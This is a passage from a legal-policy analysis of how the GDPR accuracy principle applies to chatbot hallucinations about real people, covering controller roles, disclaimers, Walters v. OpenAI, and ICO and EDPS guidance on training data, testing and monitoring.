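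A relative approach could help a company that only stores a copy of a language model. The law firm VISCHER proposed something similar a year before the ruling. Its *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) argues for judging a model from the standpoint of the people who write the prompts and can see the output. On that approach, a model that staff use only to summarise technical manuals might contain no personal data for their employer, while an identical copy behind a public chatbot would contain some.

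The judgment does not settle the dispute over parameters, however. Deloitte held comments that were clearly about or from somebody, and the issue was whether it could find out who. Hamburg, by contrast, argues that the parameters contain no information about anyone. The judgment also does not help a provider whose chatbot names Ms Gray in its answer, because every reader can tell from the name who the answer is about.

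### Developer, deployer and user

A chatbot's answer may have more than one controller. When one company trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it, that company is probably the only one responsible for the service. Responsibility is harder to assign when the housing association builds a chatbot for its staff on someone else's model, and the chatbot falsely describes Mr Baker as a debtor.

The association chose to use the chatbot for managing rent, so it is a controller of that answer. If the association reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer might be a processor, which handles data only on a controller's instructions. The developer might instead be a joint controller, or a separate controller if it keeps the conversations for its own purposes, such as training. The Hamburg DPA tells organisations to settle these roles before they start using the model. The EDPB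 also wants the roles settled in advance and notes that development and deployment may involve successive or joint controllers, but it does not assign a role to each company.

If the association downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer sees neither the question nor the answer. One can argue that the developer therefore decides nothing about the statement on Mr Baker and cannot be the controller for it. But the developer selected the training text and decided how strongly to train the model to decline when uncertain, and the association can change little of this. The ICO's view that both are likely to be in breach when inaccurate training data contribute to a harmful output partly supports shared responsibility. That view fits Mr Baker's case less well if the training data were correct and the model still produced a false statement.

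Regulators also differ over how unlawful training affects a deployer. The Hamburg DPA holds that only the developer is responsible for unlawful training, which does not make later use of the model unlawful. If the model retains personal data, the EDPB expects the deployer to assess the training appropriately, for instance by checking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use, but the GDPR still applies to any personal data that the deployer processes when running it. Both positions concern whether the training was lawful, and neither requires the deployer to check the facts in the training text.

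Users can also be controllers. The GDPR normally exempts someone who asks about a neighbour out of curiosity, because it does not apply to purely personal or household activities, but this exemption does not cover the company that runs the chatbot. An employer that copies the false conviction into Daniel Marsh's application file is not exempt and becomes responsible for the accuracy of that record.

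It is less clear how far a user's prompt shifts responsibility for the answer itself. A provider could argue that a user who asks why Ms Gray went bankrupt, when she did not, has determined both the subject and the falsehood. But the provider offers a service that answers questions about anyone, and it chooses the model and the filters. A court could reasonably hold that the provider keeps at least part of the duty because it decides how the service responds, even though the user decides what to ask.

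### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, could have changed whether the accuracy principle applies to a model's parameters. According to the National Law Review, the Commission wanted the definition of personal data to state that information is not necessarily personal data for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person". The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the aim as giving AI companies more flexibility. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation without the means to identify the people concerned.

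A company that stored a model but could not extract anyone's data from it might have used this wording to argue that the GDPR did not apply to the model file. The wording would hardly have helped a company whose chatbot states a named councillor's birthday.

According to an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, none of the proposal's wording was new and it reflected existing case law. But in a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators to reject the proposal because they believed it went against the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

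The member states sided with the regulators and kept the present definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position adds a provision on pseudonymisation. The position also clarifies the legal grounds for using personal data to train AI, and would allow some use of sensitive data with safeguards. The campaign group noyb attacked these changes in *AI* (2026) as "massive loopholes for AI". Parliament had not agreed its own position by 22 October.

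The dispute does not appear to cover the duty of accuracy, since the only change to Article 5 that Kennedys list concerns the reuse of data. Easier legal grounds for training would not remove the duty either, because a controller must have a legal ground and also comply with every principle in Article 5. A developer with a clearer right to train on the article about Ms Gray would still have to keep its copy of her birthday correct.

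## Can a chatbot's purpose, or a warning to users, excuse false answers?

A company whose chatbot invents a birthday for Ms Gray could accept that the answer is her personal data but still deny breaching the accuracy principle. It could argue that the law judges accuracy by purpose, and that it built the chatbot to write fluent text, not to state facts about councillors. It could also point to the warning under the text box that answers may be wrong. Regulators in the UK and the EU published views on these arguments in April and May 2024 and did not entirely agree.

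### The ICO's argument from purpose

In its April 2024 consultation, the ICO proposed asking what an application is for before deciding how accurate its outputs must be. It said that a tool that helps game designers think up storylines does not necessarily need accurate outputs, even though the tool could attach invented facts to real people. A tool that summarises customer complaints does need accurate outputs, because staff cannot deal properly with a complaint if the summary is wrong. For applications in between, the ICO looks at how people use the output. The more an organisation uses a model to make decisions about people, or the more users rely on it for "information rather than inspiration", the more accuracy should matter in design and testing.

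The argument builds on the GDPR's instruction to judge inaccuracy "having regard to the purposes" of the processing. It also resembles the reasoning in *Nowak* that wrong exam answers are not inaccurate data, because they show what the candidate knew. Similarly, a game designer who asks for a plot about a corrupt mayor wants an invented bribe, and correcting the plot to match a real mayor's honest record would make it useless.

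The ICO attached the condition that developers should have controls, such as limits in customer contracts, to stop people from using a model for factual purposes if it is not accurate enough for them. An organisation that offers a model to the public should also ensure that people do not use it in ways its known accuracy cannot support. A company therefore cannot ignore customers who run background checks with its product just because it calls the product a creative tool.

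Twenty-five organisations and one member of the public replied to the ICO's consultation. According to its December 2024 response, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, technology companies, creative industries and financial firms generally agreed that the necessary degree of accuracy depends on purpose. But of the nine respondents who used the survey form, four agreed with the analysis as a whole and four were unsure.

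Some of the eight replies from the creative industries doubted that a creative purpose should lower the standard of accuracy. They were concerned that models can generate an artist's likeness and misrepresent the artist. A law firm argued that accuracy matters less in creative work because nobody presents the content as fact. That is true of a novel whose readers know it is a novel, but other creative content can lose its context. A fan might generate a mock interview with a real singer as a joke, and someone else might post it without the prompt that explains the joke. Readers would then treat the interview as factual.

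The ICO acknowledged the concerns about likeness and deepfakes, and noted that online safety, copyright and criminal law also cover them. It said its position was "largely the same". It had presented the April text as emerging thinking and warned readers not to take it as a sign that any particular practice was lawful.

### What the ChatGPT taskforce concluded

The EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023, after the Garante acted against the service in Italy. Its job was to help national regulators cooperate and exchange information on possible enforcement, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The taskforce published a report in May 2024.

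The taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing is to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide factually accurate information. It said the way OpenAI trains the system can lead to made-up outputs, but users are likely to take the answers as fact, including answers about individuals. It considered OpenAI's transparency measures helpful in preventing misunderstanding but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024).

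The concession about training is narrow, because training a model and answering a question with it are separate kinds of processing, and each can have its own purpose. A company may train a model only to predict text, but it then runs a service that answers people's questions. If the chatbot gives a user a false date for Ms Gray's birthday, the purpose of the training does not explain why that date would be good enough for the user.

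These views were preliminary, because national investigations were still under way and the taskforce was describing common ground among regulators rather than deciding a case. Reuters summarised the report as finding that OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output were not enough, but the sentence it quoted concerns only transparency measures. A company could accept that sentence and still argue that its filters, training and correction procedures, together with its warnings, meet the accuracy duty. The Garante later drew on the report in its own case against OpenAI.

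### Who decides what a general assistant is for?

The purpose argument works best for a product with one use. A general assistant has many, even when every request concerns the same person.

| Request to the assistant | Does the user need true statements about Ms Gray? |
|---|---|
| Write a limerick about Councillor Gray and a pothole | No, if the joke is obvious |
| Draft a letter to her about the pothole | Only a few, such as her name and office |
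| Summarise this article about her | Yes, or the summary will mislead |
| When was she born? | Yes, since the date is the whole answer |
| Has she ever been bankrupt? | Yes, and a false answer could damage her career |

Santa Clara University's *Certainly, Here Is a Blog Post* raises the same difficulty. Users need not check the facts in a poem a chatbot writes for them, but they must check its answers to other questions, and both come from the same product. Checking is more necessary when people associate the company behind the chatbot with looking things up.

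Developers of generative AI told the ICO that deployers and users are mainly responsible for accurate outputs because they alone define the purpose. This is plausible when a games studio builds a story tool on someone else's model, since the studio decides what the tool is for. It is less plausible when a company offers its own assistant directly to the public, since the company decides what kinds of question the assistant will answer.

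The developers' argument could also leave nobody owing Ms Gray a duty of accuracy for the chatbot's answer. If users alone decided why a chatbot produces an answer, they might be the only controllers, and the GDPR exempts private individuals who ask out of curiosity. A financial services respondent to the ICO's consultation took the more workable position that developers cannot foresee every use of a model but remain primarily accountable for the quality of its output.

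### Stated purpose and actual use

Even if the company sets the purpose, its description of that purpose may differ from how people use the product. OpenAI described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" when it defended an American libel case, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. Many people do use it for drafting, but users also ask it factual questions, such as when a councillor was born, and the company knows they do.

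If a chatbot's stated purpose alone determined whether its answers counted as accurate, a company could define that purpose so broadly, for example as "generating text", that no answer would ever be inaccurate. A lender could likewise avoid the accuracy principle by declaring that its purpose was to produce scores, whether or not they described its customers. The GDPR makes this harder by requiring purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate.

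*Nowak* offers less support here than for the story tool. It allows false content where the purpose requires it, which is different from tolerating errors because they are hard to prevent. An examiner needs the candidate's wrong answers, and a game designer may need an invented bribe. But a false birthday for Ms Gray does not help the user who asked for her birthday, and it is unlikely to serve any purpose the company would advertise.

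Actual use cannot be the only test either. A company that sells a story tool should not become responsible for a background check just because one customer mistakes a fictional villain's biography for a real person's. A sensible standard would cover the uses the company offers its product for, as well as uses it knows about or should expect but does little to prevent. The ICO's condition leads to roughly this result, though the ICO did not word it that way.

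That condition brings the ICO's position close to the taskforce's. The provider of a general assistant knows that users ask it for facts about people. It can make those answers accurate enough for that use, or have the assistant decline questions it cannot answer reliably, for instance about private individuals. If it does neither, calling the assistant a creative tool will not excuse false answers under the ICO's approach, because users take the answers as fact. The taskforce would probably object for the same reason.

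The main remaining difference between the ICO and the taskforce concerns warnings. The ICO lists labels and clear information about accuracy among the measures that may prevent unsuitable use. A company could read this as permission to label its chatbot and do nothing more, which the taskforce's conclusion rules out. But the ICO also expects developers to research whether people use a model in line with what they have been told about its accuracy, so a label that users ignore is not enough even by the ICO's standard.

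### What a warning leaves unchanged

The accuracy principle requires inaccurate data to be erased or rectified, and a disclaimer under the text box does neither. The false birthday stays on the screen, and the next user who asks may receive it again. noyb's *AI hallucinations* makes this objection in connection with a March 2025 complaint about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as a murderer. Joakim Söderberg, a noyb lawyer, said that a "tiny disclaimer" was clearly not enough.

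A warning is also addressed to users, not to Ms Gray, the person the accuracy principle protects. Users can read it and decide whether to trust the answer, but she may never learn that anyone asked about her. If a user copies the answer into an email, the warning does not go with it.

The ICO recommends labelling an inference as a "statistically informed guess", and the provider could cite this in defence of its warning. But the usual chatbot warning is less specific than the lender's note about Ms Evans, which concerned one score and identified the payment she disputed. The warning is the same under every answer, so a user cannot tell from it whether the birthday the chatbot gives for Ms Gray is less reliable than the one it gives for Einstein.

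The provider could still argue that the warning changes the answer's meaning, so that "Helen Gray was born on 3 September" amounts to "Helen Gray may have been born on 3 September", which is not false in the same way. That argument has some force in England, where the High Court has drawn on defamation law to decide what disputed personal data mean. But the provider would have to read the same doubt into every sentence the chatbot produces, including those it wants customers to trust.

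### Do warnings reward weak effort?

In its reply to the ICO, a law firm objected that if communication and disclaimers alone were enough to comply, developers might put fewer resources into making their models statistically accurate. Suppose one company trains its model to decline when it is unsure, at some expense and to the annoyance of some users, while a competitor only adds a sentence to its website. If the law treated both as compliant, the first company would gain no legal advantage from the more useful measure. The ICO published the objection but did not answer it directly, though it stressed that a model's statistical accuracy must suit its final use.

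However, AEI, an American think tank, argued in June 2025 that giving companies legal credit for warnings encourages them to be open about their products' faults. If warnings never counted, a company might see little legal benefit in publishing one.

Some companies may have a commercial reason to leave warnings out. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who said that removing medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so increases use. Companies that do warn users may weaken the warning through their own advertising. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also markets the system, and that promoting the system as reliable invites people not to check its answers.

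The taskforce's position addresses both concerns about incentives. Under it, warnings count toward transparency, so companies still have a legal reason to publish them, but a warning alone does not meet the separate duty of accuracy.

### Do users heed warnings?

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on how people deal with errors in AI answers. They concluded that general warnings were among the easiest measures to introduce but had the weakest and most mixed effects.

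In one of the experiments, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After the students chose one, they saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Some also saw a prominent warning, in ChatGPT's own wording, that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

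The result is less certain than the title suggests. The estimate was so imprecise that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier studies, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. The result might be different for users who normally believe what a chatbot tells them.

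Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested how people reasoned after reading a misleading ChatGPT-generated article that argued tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 American adults, placing ChatGPT's standard warning after the article had no significant effect on readers' trust in AI or on how far the article influenced them. A longer explanation of why AI systems produce falsehoods lowered trust in general, but the article still influenced those who read the explanation.

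In a second experiment, the researchers corrected the misleading content itself. This reduced the article's influence, and that influence disappeared when they combined the correction with the general explanation. This suggests that a specific correction would help someone like Ms Gray more than a general caution would, although she can hardly get a correction if she never learns of the false answer.

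People may also say that they trust a chatbot less and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery may be harder to resist than a false fact because it concerns the user's opinion of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about hallucinations have equally limited effects.

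In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data made no significant difference to how trustworthy the 508 participants considered the chatbot or how credible they found its information on sunscreen. The participants' ratings depended mainly on attitudes they already held.

The best evidence for warnings comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They gave 400 people AI advice, half of which was wrong, and some participants saw a reminder to verify it at the end of every piece. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, the reminder reduced both reliance on bad advice and rejection of good advice. It was the only one of the three measures tested that significantly improved people's ability to tell which advice to follow on these questions.

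The reminder brought no such improvement when people had to estimate quantities, and it did not significantly raise the number of correct final answers on either task. The researchers also expect that users who see the same sentence every day may learn to ignore it. Still, the logic result shows that a warning can work when it appears in the answer itself and the user can check the advice, as participants could by rereading the logic question.

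An employer who asks about an applicant often has no such means. Suppose a chatbot falsely states that an applicant, Daniel Marsh, has a conviction for fraud. To follow the warning "Check important info", the employer would have to confirm that he has no such conviction, perhaps through an official check that takes weeks or is not available for the job. Rejecting him and interviewing someone else would be easier. None of these five studies used a false statement about a real person, so none measured how often this happens.

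More specific signals look more promising. UC Irvine (2025) reported research led by Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers but were better at judging it when the wording expressed uncertainty. The review by Blanchard and colleagues also found that citing sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers, and that people catch more errors when they know where a system tends to fail. A user would learn far more from "No source gives a birthday for Councillor Gray" than from a permanent line about possible mistakes. It would also replace a false answer with a true one, so its main benefit would be to improve the output rather than to warn about it.

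### Why warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*

An American court gave warnings much more weight. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in the state of Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

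The court gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters; Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault; and he could not show any recoverable damages (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

The first two reasons rested partly on warnings. Text below ChatGPT's input box said that it might produce inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". Riehl had also received replies that ChatGPT could not open the link to the complaint and had no information from the period when it was filed. He knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he admitted not believing the claim. In considering whether OpenAI was at fault, the court took into account the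 company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce falsehoods. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court replied that accepting this argument would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, however careful the developer had been. The ICO takes a similar view of the accuracy principle, saying that an AI system need not be 100% statistically accurate to comply, though defamation law and data-protection law differ more on other points.

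| Question | Defamation in *Walters* | Accuracy principle |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter whether the reader believed the statement? | Yes, and Riehl did not | Not expressly, though UK law also covers misleading data |
| Who must show whether the company took enough care? | Walters, who offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done | The controller, which must be able to demonstrate compliance |
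| Must the person prove damage? | Walters needed recoverable damages and conceded that he had suffered no actual loss | Not to have inaccurate data corrected |

A company could therefore win a defamation case because the only reader was sceptical and still have to correct the same statement under the GDPR. Even within defamation law, the OpenAI case is a weak guide to what would happen if a false answer did real harm, because Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Goldman considers the claim too weak to teach much, but observes that this kind of lawsuit has no future if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat defamation claims.

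Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving warnings the same weight. As people come to trust AI and use it for everyday decisions, courts may find it harder to accept that a reasonable user would not take an answer as fact. A claimant in England might still lose on similar facts, but perhaps for another reason. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show if the only reader did not believe the statement.

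Other rulings have focused more on the organisation that provides the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. In 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because only Google can influence what its AI produces.

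The Munich judges also noted that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if people had to verify every source and statement, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*. A company that offers quick answers to save people the trouble of searching can hardly defend false ones by warning users to check each answer themselves. The claimants were publishing companies and so not data subjects, and Google said the ruling was not yet final.

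## What do regulators ask developers and deployers to do?

A company that cannot excuse false answers with a warning has to prevent them, but the binding rules on how to do so are very general. The GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data and to be able to demonstrate compliance, but its accuracy clause does not mention training text, tests or filters. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce held that the technical difficulty of preventing false outputs does not release a controller from the duty. A provider responding to Ms Gray's complaint therefore has to show what it did about false outputs, and cannot just point out that all language models make mistakes. Regulators' guidance is the best indication of what they will look for.

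The ICO listed steps for developers and deployers in its 2024 consultation. These are policy positions, so a company that skips one has not automatically broken the law, but it may have to show that it met the accuracy principle in another way. The table lists the steps by stage.

| Stage | Developers should | Deployers should |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Know whether it contains current facts, historical information, opinions, inferences or AI-generated text about people | |
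| Testing | Document how the data's accuracy affects outputs, and consider whether outputs are accurate enough for the model's purpose | Consider how inaccurate data and outputs could affect people |
| Release | Tell deployers and users what they found | Restrict queries or filter outputs, and explain how accurate the application is and what it is for |
| Use | Research whether people use the model as intended | Monitor use, and improve the information and restrictions if necessary |

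The EDPS has published more detailed guidance, but only for the EU's own institutions, which are subject to a separate regulation, the EUDPR. Its accuracy clause matches the GDPR's. The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), revised that October, covers the use of generative AI, and in November the EDPS (2025) added guidance on managing the risks of AI systems in general. Neither document binds private companies, but both show them how a European regulator applies almost the same wording. A company that sells AI to an EU institution should also expect its customer to ask questions about the points they cover.

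### Training data

The ICO's five categories matter because a model can learn the same sentence from different kinds of text. "Helen Gray is a councillor" is a current fact on the council's website but a historical one in a 2019 archive. A columnist's remark that she is lazy is an opinion, and a marketing firm's estimate that she probably owns a dog is an inference. A biography of her that another chatbot wrote may contain an invented birthday, which a new model would learn in the same way as a date from a newspaper.

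If a developer knows how people will use its model, the ICO expects it to select training data that are accurate enough for that use. If it cannot foresee every use, it should tell deployers and users about the model's limits. The ICO also questioned the practice of selecting text from social media and forums and giving more weight to posts with high engagement. A rumour about a councillor may well get more replies than the correction, so a model trained this way could learn the rumour more thoroughly than the correction. The ICO asked for evidence on how developers reconcile this practice with the accuracy principle, but did not prohibit it.

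The EDPS proposes that an institution write a policy describing the data it will collect, how it will prepare them, how it will measure their quality and what quality is good enough. The institution should then measure samples against that threshold and repeat the audit regularly. The EDPS also suggests comparing the data with trusted sources, having experts review them, recording where they came from and using one format for dates. Mixed formats can cause errors because 03/09 means 3 September in Britain and 9 March in the United States.

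One of the EDPS's suggestions shows how improving a dataset can conflict with accuracy about a person. The guidance advises checking unusual values, such as a date of birth that would make someone more than 100 years old. Staff can correct an error by hand, remove it, or replace it with a statistical estimate such as the average of the other values. Suppose a file gives Ms Gray's year of birth as 1875 instead of 1975, and the average in the file is 1982. Substituting the average makes the dataset more realistic, but the entry about her is still false and is now much harder to notice. An engineer may reasonably accept this in data used only to find general patterns, but a record that anyone might use to make a statement about Ms Gray would need the date checked or deleted.

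The EDPS is also stricter about web scraping, warning that collecting personal data this way may not comply with the accuracy principle if nobody assesses how reliable the sources are. Belgium's regulator connects data quality with discrimination. According to *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026), its guidance requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and requires high-risk AI systems to use high-quality, unbiased data.

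### The dispute over ground truth

Several organisations, including a large developer of generative AI, told the ICO that nobody could check whether the personal data in training data are correct, because there is no ground truth to compare them with. The ICO explains that such a check would involve comparing the training data with their source and establishing that the source was right. A program could compare the developer's copy of Ms Gray's birthday with the newspaper article. To confirm that the article was right, the developer would need to see her birth certificate or call her, and it can't do that for everyone named on the web.

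Second, the developers argued that using only accurate personal data would make the training text less diverse and the model worse. For example, an article that gives someone's birthday incorrectly still helps a model learn English.

The ICO reports that a media organisation and many respondents from finance and the creative industries objected that developers disclose too little for anyone else to judge the data. Replies from the creative industries included the British Copyright Council's *ICO consultation on Accuracy of training data and model outputs* (2024), sent on behalf of bodies that represent more than 500,000 creators and performers. Creative organisations also told the ICO that scraped web data very probably contain errors about people. Academics recommended independent audits.

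An audit would address part of the developers' objection, because auditors can estimate a collection's accuracy without checking all of it. If they checked a random sample of 1,000 statements about people and found 50 false, they could estimate the error rate for the whole collection at 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. They would still need a reliable source for each statement in the sample, which is easier to find for a head of government than for a tenant. But the ICO asks developers to have a good understanding of how accurate their data are, which is a much smaller task than certifying every sentence.

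In its December 2024 response, the ICO accepted that there can be limits to validating ground truth, but held that developers must still understand the accuracy of their training data and be open about it. It said that accurate data would not stop hallucinations but "can constrain the margin of error". This is consistent with what is known about why models err, but the ICO did not estimate how much accurate data would help.

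The EDPS takes a different view of the trade-off with performance, saying that more data does not necessarily give better results. It recommends carefully designed datasets that put quality before quantity. That advice suits an institution building a tool for one task better than a company training a general assistant, which needs text on almost everything. A possible compromise, from the EDPS's risk guidance, is to develop systems with anonymised data wherever possible and otherwise to consider pseudonymised data. The newspaper article is just as useful for learning English without Ms Gray's name. But a model trained this way could tell users less about politicians and other people they have good reason to ask about.

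Li, Yi and Chen criticise the emphasis on accuracy for a different reason. After answering the ICO's consultation for CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, they developed a broader argument about regulation in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). They point out that in politics, history and ethics the truth is often disputed and changes over time, so "ground truth" may simply be the dominant opinion. For personal data, this objection applies to statements with no right answer, such as whether Ms Gray was a good chair of the planning committee, but not to facts such as her date of birth.

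Li and colleagues also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to reduce false statements cause other harm because people come to trust the system too much. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers about people are false and users catch nine in ten of those, so 2% of all answers mislead someone. If the developer cuts the errors to 5%, but users become more trusting and catch only four in ten, 3% will mislead someone. This invented example shows only that the paradox is possible. Li and colleagues rely mainly on conceptual arguments and other people's research, and they do not suggest that developers should stop improving accuracy.

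They also argue that an answer can mislead without containing a false fact, through what it emphasises or leaves out. This is a good objection to relying on test scores, but a weaker objection to the accuracy principle, at least in the UK, where the law counts misleading data as inaccurate.

### Testing

The EDPS adopts the ICO's distinction between accuracy and statistical accuracy. The ICO treats a poor error rate mainly as a fairness problem, but the EDPS holds that failing to assess statistical accuracy can itself create a risk of breaching the accuracy principle, because errors about people may then go unnoticed. On this view, if the housing association deployed a chatbot without testing it and the chatbot called Mr Baker a debtor, the association would struggle to show that it had taken every reasonable step.

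In its generative AI guidance, the EDPS tells developers to use one set of examples for adjusting the model and a separate set for the final evaluation. Otherwise they could tune the model until it did well on the questions meant to test it. The EDPS calls the resulting score only an indicator, since these scores usually have little to do with data protection. Its risk guidance adds tests with unusual cases and with inputs designed to cause errors. For a chatbot that answers questions about people, these tests could cover two people with the same name, a question with a false premise, and someone who appears in a single document.

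The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American technology think tank ITIF, asked the ICO to recognise alternatives to statistical accuracy when judging a model's performance and reliability (*Comments to the ICO on the Accuracy of Training Data*, 2024). The request has some merit, because the share of right answers does not show whether a model declined to answer the remaining questions or got them wrong. Researchers already use different measures within a single field. Li and colleagues cite a review of studies that evaluated language models for legal work, in which 31% reported accuracy, 30% precision and 32% recall. The most common measure, at 41%, was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

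AI agents need another kind of test because they work in several steps. According to Li and colleagues, a report published by the EDPB distinguishes accuracy on the whole task from accuracy at each step. Suppose an employer's agent compiles a report on the job applicant Daniel Marsh by searching the web, choosing the pages about him, extracting facts and writing them up. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If the agent chooses pages about a different Daniel Marsh, it can produce a false report even if it carries out the next two steps perfectly.

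The relevant law for a chatbot's false statement about a councillor is still mostly the GDPR, because the EU's AI Act adds little at this stage for ordinary chatbots. The Act's accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems, so it applies to a general-purpose model only when someone uses the model in a high-risk area such as recruitment. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties on "systemic" risks, but Li and colleagues note that the code of practice for those duties does not list hallucination as one.

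### Release

When a model is released, the ICO places the duty to pass on information about accuracy first on the developer. It also suggests that developers check for unsuitable uses by analysing how customers use the model when they access it through the developer's servers.

Respondents to the consultation generally supported openness about statistical accuracy, and one trade body called it essential. Technology companies suggested technical reports and model cards, short documents that describe a model and its test results. But some respondents said that too much disclosure would create unrealistic expectations, since a developer may not foresee every use or have any contact with the product's users. The Center for Data Innovation wanted the ICO to narrow down what developers should disclose, to avoid confusion. Many respondents asked for examples of sufficient information. The ICO did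 not provide any, but said it would consider this for future guidance.

The EDPS says that an institution using someone else's system or data must obtain contractual assurances and documentation on how the supplier ensured accuracy, including how it collected, labelled and cleaned the data and what gaps it found. The risk guidance sets out questions for suppliers: how they tested the model, on what data and with what results, and whether its rates of false positives and false negatives differ between groups of people. The EDPS admits that many suppliers may give vague or limited answers about their data, but regards some transparency as fundamental.

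A small customer such as the housing association has little power to make a large developer answer, but it can decide not to buy. In one of the EDPS's examples, an EU institution considers a generative AI system that would score job applicants. After studying the documentation, including the system's precision, it decides not to use the system at least until there are clear signs that the risk of bias has gone and the precision has improved. The EDPS suggests that a simpler program that counts years of experience might be enough. More generally, it advises institutions to reconsider using a generative AI system if they cannot maintain accuracy.

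The advice to consider simpler tools deserves more attention. If the records are correct, an ordinary database query can show whether Mr Baker is behind with his rent by subtracting his payments from the rent due, without inventing anything. A language model might still be useful for writing him a polite letter about the result.

### Use

Once an application is running, the ICO expects the deployer to do most of the work, and suggests measures such as restricting what users can ask and filtering the system's answers. For instance, the association could have its chatbot refuse questions about criminal records and block any answer that connects a named tenant with a crime. This filter will also block some true statements, such as a tenant's own report of a burglary, and miss false ones that nobody anticipated. Whether a company can satisfy the accuracy duty with a filter and leave the model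 unchanged matters most after a complaint, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* regards it as an open question.

For monitoring, the ICO suggests analysing users' questions or the outputs they share publicly. One developer replied that this would not always be feasible. It is hardly feasible for a developer whose customers have downloaded the model and run it on their own computers. Monitoring also creates a privacy problem that the list of steps does not mention. Users' questions contain personal data about themselves and others, so a deployer that searches them for false statements about Ms Gray will process a good deal of other private information.

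The EDPS asks for regular monitoring of outputs with human oversight. In its example, an institution uses generative AI to summarise job applications. Staff first make sure that the applicants' documents are up to date, which protects input accuracy, and then compare every summary with the documents, which protects output accuracy. If a comparison takes three minutes, 200 applications need ten hours of work, which may use up much of the time the system saved. The method also requires a document to compare with. The provider of a public chatbot cannot have staff check every answer before the user receives it.

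The EDPS's risk guidance also covers drift, giving the example of a credit-scoring model trained on loans made in stable times and then used to score applicants during an economic crisis. It recommends monitoring, retraining and giving users a way to report errors. A report from Ms Gray would be especially valuable because she knows her own birthday, but she could not submit one through a form that only users can reach.

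According to Li and colleagues, the Swedish regulator's 2025 guidance presents the accuracy principle as a practical means of reducing hallucinations. It highlights retrieving documents before answering, setting confidence thresholds and having people review outputs. The ICO also lists retrieval and confidence scores, but only as possibilities. It later acknowledged that many of the proposed safeguards might have technical limits or lack robust testing. It had received little evidence on whether any technical measure worked in practice.

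In May 2026 the ICO (2026) said it would work on the statutory code and separate guidance on AI agents over the following year. Test results from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what the technical measures can do.

### Answering from retrieved sources

Technology companies described retrieval to the ICO as a way to ensure accuracy. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, web browsing cut the share of false claims in gpt-5-thinking's biographies by almost three-quarters, to 1%, which suggests that retrieval reduces errors but does not ensure accuracy.

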